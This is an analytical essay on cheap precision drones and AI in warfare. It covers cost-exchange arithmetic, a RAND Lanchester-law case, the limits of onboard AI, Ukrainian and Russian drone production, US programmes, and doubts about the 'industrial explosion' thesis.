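Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for cheap uncrewed weapons that are accurate and available in large numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why accuracy used to be expensive. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. From the late 1970s the United States invested in satellites, aircraft and guided munitions that together could reliably hit distant targets, and it accepted a smaller force in exchange. Few other countries could afford the whole system or had the trained people to run it.

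Better manufacturing, commercial satellites, AI and the spread of technical knowledge have since made basic precision cheap. Iran builds the Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that flies to a target and explodes, and the Houthi movement in Yemen makes its own versions. Michael Horowitz says in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Middle East shows the character of warfare has already changed.

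Horowitz and Schwartz argue that a success rate of 10% or 20% is enough for an attacker using Shahed drones. Suppose a Shahed costs $30,000 and one in ten gets through. Each hit then costs the attacker $300,000, while a defender who stops the other nine with one $1 million missile each spends $9 million.

But defenders can use cheap drones too. According to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, a Ukrainian charity called the Prytula Foundation has funded interceptor drones that it says cost under $2,000 each and can bring down Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed. Even if a defender needed five interceptors for every Geran, it would spend less than $10,000 to destroy a $30,000 drone. The advantage that Horowitz and Schwartz saw in 2024 therefore belonged to whichever side had adopted cheap drones first, and it may not last.

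### 950 drones against 300 jets

RAND, the American research organisation, published a more formal case for numbers in January 2026. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Mission command means that senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it.)

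ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the report's example of quantity against quality. One side has 300 superb autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper drones. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which the strength of a force is

lethality × number²

The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to divide its fire among. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 1 × 950², or 902,500. If both sides fight to the end, the drones win with about 304 left.

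Burdette and colleagues estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 jets, so the drone side wins after spending a third less than the jet side. If both sides spent the same, the drone side would have 1,410 drones, and each jet would have to be more than 22 times as lethal as a drone for the jets to win.

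That is a harder test than the value-to-cost condition for AI models, under which 4.7 times as good would be enough, because the square law squares the cost ratio, and 4.7² is about 22.

The ninefold advantage is the one the German Me 262 jet had over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Three Mustangs per jet were enough to cancel it. Burdette and colleagues think a ninefold lead in quality is probably about the largest possible against a capable opponent. They also expect AI to make large numbers of aircraft cheaper, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

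The result depends heavily on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If the battle breaks up into one-on-one fights, strength is lethality × number. The jets then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. Matching them would take 2,700 drones, which would cost as much as 574 jets.

The drones also have to attack together. An air force with enough drones to win a single combined attack may lose if it can't get them all to the same place at the same time. Suppose the 950 drones attack in two equal waves. By the square law, the jets destroy the first wave and have about 255 aircraft left, then destroy the second and still have 200.

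The cost ratio is also weak because it compares a robot with a crewed fighter, when the maker of an expensive jet could save money by leaving out the pilot too. Comparing two robots would be fairer, and the ratio might well be smaller than 4.7. One aircraft from 1945 is little evidence for a limit on quality. The coalition that defeated Iraq's large army in 1991 lost fewer than 200 Americans, although Burdette and colleagues could reply that Iraq was not a capable enough opponent to count.

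The report's findings are also in some tension, because Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make hiding easier, for instance by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. A force that can't tell real targets from decoys can't concentrate its fire, which the square law requires. On the other hand, an army with many cheap machines can afford more decoys. Burdette and colleagues make a good case that AI makes large forces cheaper, but their battle example shows only that numbers win under conditions that favor them.

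### Range, payload and jamming

A difference in the quality of drones can outweigh a large difference in numbers, at least in simulation. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated two fighting drone swarms and found that when the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, the defenders became nearly useless, as if the attacking swarm were 10 to 100 times larger. A defender below that range would do better to buy longer-ranged weapons than more drones. The result applies to one simulated scenario, and the threshold would be different in others.

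Payload matters as well. An early Shahed carries about 50 kg of explosive, while the JASSM, an American air-launched missile that can cost $2 million, carries a warhead of about 450 kg. If a Shahed costs $30,000 and one in ten arrives, the attacker pays $6,000 for every kilogram that reaches the target. With the JASSM, the attacker pays about $4,400 per kilogram, provided the missile always arrives. If one in five Shaheds arrives, they are cheaper per kilogram, at $3,000. But if each explosion is too small to break into a deep bunker, sending more Shaheds won't destroy it.

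Jamming is the most common defence against small drones, because it can cut the radio link to the pilot and block satellite navigation. Expensive drones don't always withstand it better than cheap ones. The American Switchblade costs roughly $100,000 and did badly in Ukraine. Steckler writes that its limited testing had not prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there. Many cheaper Ukrainian drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot.

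Horowitz and Schwartz want the United States to keep expensive weapons. An enemy can't use cheap drones to overwhelm a submarine or stealth aircraft that it can't find. They propose using cheap weapons to exhaust the defences and expensive ones to destroy the main target. That seems right for a country rich enough to buy both.

Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, doubts that drones have changed war fundamentally. Mandle sees them as the latest step in a longer revolution in information technology, useful in battle but not decisive for strategy, and thinks only full autonomy might change this. Drones already have large tactical effects. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, a Ukrainian news report, says the number of drones has changed Russian assaults, which once used groups of 30 to 50 people.

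### Why the best model stays on the ground

The most common drones in Ukraine are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by watching the picture from the drone's camera. The best available AI model is far too big to run on the drone and replace the pilot.

The eight Nvidia B300 chips that Kimi K3 needs together draw about 11 kilowatts. Even if a small drone could lift them, a 200-watt-hour battery would run them for only about a minute, with no power left for the propellers. Some Russian and Ukrainian drones carry Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer designed to be built into machines. One common version, the Jetson Orin Nano, has 8 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 195 of them to hold K3's weights.

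A drone also can't share its computer among hundreds of users, as a data centre can. A million drones with onboard AI need a million sets of chips and memory, and their price is part of the $500 floor in the cost formula.

Engineers can shrink a model to fit on a small device, but this lowers its quality. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than the versions in laboratories. Models that reason about what they see take far too long to reach a decision. Extra sensors improve navigation but add weight and use power. Larger aircraft can carry the necessary hardware more easily, and Steckler expects uncrewed fighters to become capable of autonomy sooner than small expendable drones.

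Alternatively, the drone can send its pictures to a large model elsewhere and receive instructions. This works until an enemy jams the link or the drone drops below the radio horizon. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, and in principle a model on a computer at the pilot's end could process the video sent through it. But the cable limits the drone's range, and the computer still has to be small enough to bring near the front.

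A large model can be more useful before the drone takes off, when it can label training images for a small model, write guidance software, or test tactics in a simulator. A quality lead in large models then improves weapons indirectly, by lowering the software part of their cost. This work still requires data about real battlefields. The robotaxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the same places where its cars operate, and the cars still sometimes need help from remote staff. No army has comparable data for an unfamiliar battlefield. Ukraine has more battlefield data than most, and in March 2026 it opened that data to partners for training AI, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

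*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the most important military uses of AI don't involve large language models. It points to small systems for recognising targets, combining sensor data and planning flight paths. If so, a lead in the most advanced models is worth less on the battlefield than in an office. Rivals can train small models without a large data centre. Export controls have not kept Nvidia's Jetson computers out of Russian drones, because Russia buys the computers through grey-market suppliers.

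As small models catch up with large ones, drones already in storage could get better software, as long as their existing computers can run it.

### A $300 module and a trained pilot

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Such modules let a drone continue towards a target the pilot has chosen, even after it loses the radio link. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could chase and strike a target without further human help once they had locked onto it.

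Steckler cites a 2025 report by the think tank CSIS which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a $300 module has this effect on a $500 drone. With the middle of each range, a budget of $1 million gives:

| | Drones | Reach the target | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 2,000 | 300 | $3,333 |
| With the module | 1,250 | 938 | $1,067 |

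The army gets 750 fewer drones, but three times as many reach their targets. It still gives up quantity for quality, but the gain is so large that almost any army should accept the trade. Even at the least favourable ends of the ranges, the module pays for itself on any airframe that costs more than $120. A drone that reaches its target may still fail to destroy it, though, and the CSIS report found that precision remained low. Enemies will also look for ways to fool the software, as they have with smoke, decoys and heat-masking cloaks.

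Steckler reports that even with these modules, every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Soldiers told him that a pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective, so training the 2025 group that far would take about 12,500 person-years. One analyst attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

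Free copying would help most here. If a developer could put an expert pilot's skill into software that runs on a cheap drone, every drone could have that skill for only the cost of its onboard computer. Nobody has done this yet for a whole mission. Swarms, in which one person supervises many drones, are still immature, and The Fourth Law's own chief executive called their progress "overstated" in January 2026.

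### Millions of small drones, thousands of large ones

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and analysts forecast more than 4.5 million for 2025, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). РБК-Україна's estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 is close to Zelensky's figure.

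It is hard to say how many of these drones reach the front. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day, or 3.3 million a year, which is a third of what Zelensky says it makes. Some of the difference may be stocks, faulty drones or growth since the last count. Zelensky may also have been describing what factories could produce with enough orders.

Procurement figures confirm rapid growth but don't establish total production. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that its purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers' headline calls this a 370% jump in production, but 3.7 times as many is a 270% increase, and the ministry counted drones it received rather than all drones produced. Part of the money came from the European Union, which paid out €1.2 billion for Ukrainian drones and missiles that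 month.

Larger drones are much scarcer. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, they account for about 1% of Zelensky's total. Comparisons of how many drones countries build should therefore account for size.

Most published figures on Russia's drones come from Ukrainian officials and media, who have reasons both to exaggerate the threat and to play it down. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). Ukrainian military intelligence puts Russia's order for 2026 at over 100,000, or about 275 a day, and regards the order as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its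 missiles as fast as it fires them*). UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports that Russia makes 2,000 jet-powered Gerans a month and has about 10,000 older ones with piston engines in stock.

Materials limit Russian output too. Leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that this could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. That implies Russia now makes about 36,000 a year, far fewer than the 100,000 that Ukrainian intelligence says it ordered. The gap may exist because the order includes other types of drone or because the documents use an older baseline. Russia would wait years for the extra airframes, but it could install new guidance software on its existing drones in days.

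### Chinese parts and American programmes

China supplies more than 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States. Its control over components matters even more. A small drone needs a battery and several electric motors, whose magnets usually contain rare-earth metals, a market China dominates. It also needs simple chips for flight control and communications, and Steckler expects China to gain control of the market for these. American companies still lead in the advanced chips for onboard AI, but better chips can't make up for a lack of motors.

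American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive", which is hard to believe for a whole drone. American labour costs about ten times as much as labour in Ukraine, where one drone company pays its average worker $500 a month. Even if the airframe in the earlier example cost only five times as much in America, or $2,500, a million drones would cost $2,550 each, and free software would save only 2% of that.

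Even under the rules, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers, and Ukraine hasn't managed to do without them either.

The main American drone programmes have had mixed results. Replicator, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades. One Switchblade costs as much as at least a hundred of Ukraine's cheap drones. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for the shortfall, and Steckler also blames weak manufacturing.

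The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme has more than $1 billion in contracts to award. SkyFall, a Ukrainian producer working with a British partner, won the programme's first phase, which measured speed of production as well as ease of use, by more than ten points. The US Army's SkyFoundry aims to make or buy millions of drones within two to three years. That would require growth in drone production similar to Ukraine's, with much less access to Chinese parts.

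LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed drone, has been the clearest success. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks evidently found the Shahed much easier to copy than Tupolev found the B-29, but it is unclear how many LUCAS drones the firm can make.

AI can compete with weapons for hardware. Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that it needs engines from the same production lines that supply generators for AI data centres. If a country tries to run more copies of a model, its navy may therefore wait longer for ships.

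### Robots that build robots

The main counterargument is that AI could speed up the factories themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories, so the whole system doubles about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

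If they are right, military hardware must still be built, but this requirement becomes much less of a constraint. A country could use a lead in AI to gain a lead in factories, and then use those factories to build drones.

To judge the yearly doubling, suppose an economy's machines, buildings and mines are worth three times what it produces in a year. If robots did all the work and put everything they made into expansion, the stock would grow by a third each year and double in about 2.4 years, ignoring wear. Doubling in one year would require the same equipment to produce three times as much. Some factories could do this by running three shifts instead of one, since robots don't need to sleep, but steelworks, power stations and chip factories already run day and night.

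So yearly doubling is conceivable, but it needs intelligent software, robots that can do nearly every physical job, including repairs and mining, and a society that lets them build at that speed. Robots are still a long way from this in number and ability. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, mostly from China. If shipments doubled every year, they would take more than six years to reach a million a year. Many early buyers wanted robots for research or demonstrations, so shipments overstate how much useful work the robots do. Factories can use other kinds of robot, but those usually do a narrow set of jobs.

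Ukraine's drone industry shows that production can grow this fast with human workers. If Zelensky's figure is right, output has doubled about every 11 months since 2024. But Ukraine could buy motors and batteries from an enormous existing Chinese industry, and foreign governments paid part of the cost. An industrial explosion would have to expand the suppliers too, including the mines that produce their raw materials.

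The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the time robots take to double in number could fall from years to weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base it on experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, and on living things that reproduce quickly. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and falls by 20% with every doubling. It would be under a week after 18 doublings, which would take just under five years in total. By then, a million robots would have become 262 billion, more than 30 for every person alive. The 20% decline would have to continue throughout, despite any shortage of metal or energy and a change from ordinary robots to machines nobody has built. Bacteria show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they don't have to make parts such as motors, as self-copying robots would.

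The first stage is more plausible because it needs only better planning and willing workers. A tenfold rise across all industry would still be extraordinary, since Ukraine's drone output has risen less than fivefold in two years, even under the pressure of war. Factories also need machine tools, permits and power connections. AI can help plan for these, but factories would still have to wait for them.

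Even if the number of robots doubled every year, the country with the best AI wouldn't necessarily have the most robots. Starting four months earlier would give a country only 26% more robots than an otherwise equal rival. The United States would need a head start of about 2.4 years to make up for China's roughly fivefold lead in factory robots, unless American AI also made each robot much more productive.
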